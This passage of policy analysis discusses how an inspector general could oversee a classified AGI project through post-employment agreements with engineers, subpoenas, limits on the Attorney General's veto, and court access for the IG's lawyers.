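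People who work on a classified project already sign a confidentiality agreement with the government when they receive their clearance. A department could have them sign a second agreement then, promising to answer an IG's questions about the project for, say, five years after they leave. Because the government would be a party to the agreement, it would not have to rely on the firm to enforce it. In return, the government could offer to pay for travel and a lawyer.

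A signed promise to answer an inspector general's questions after leaving the project would be hard to enforce against someone determined to break it. The government would probably have to sue for money or withdraw the person's clearance. A court would also be unlikely to accept a waiver of the right against self-incrimination that covered all future questions. Some engineers would refuse to join, and AI companies already compete fiercely for them. Still, most people keep promises they have signed, and the agreement would give a nervous former employee a good reason to talk that an old employer could hardly resent.

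A subpoena for testimony would be the most reliable way to reach the engineer who resigned. Congress would have a particular reason to leave out the Attorney General's veto in an AGI project, because the project would probably be a priority for the President who appointed the Attorney General. The Department of Defense's IG already works without a veto. Without one, however, an IG could conduct an interview that damages a secret criminal investigation, perhaps into foreign espionage at the same firm. Congress could limit that danger by allowing the Attorney General a single delay of thirty or sixty days, with written reasons to the intelligence committees.

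Removing the veto would achieve little unless the IG's own lawyers could also go to court when the Justice Department did nothing. Those lawyers would need clearances, and the court would need a secure room for the hearing.
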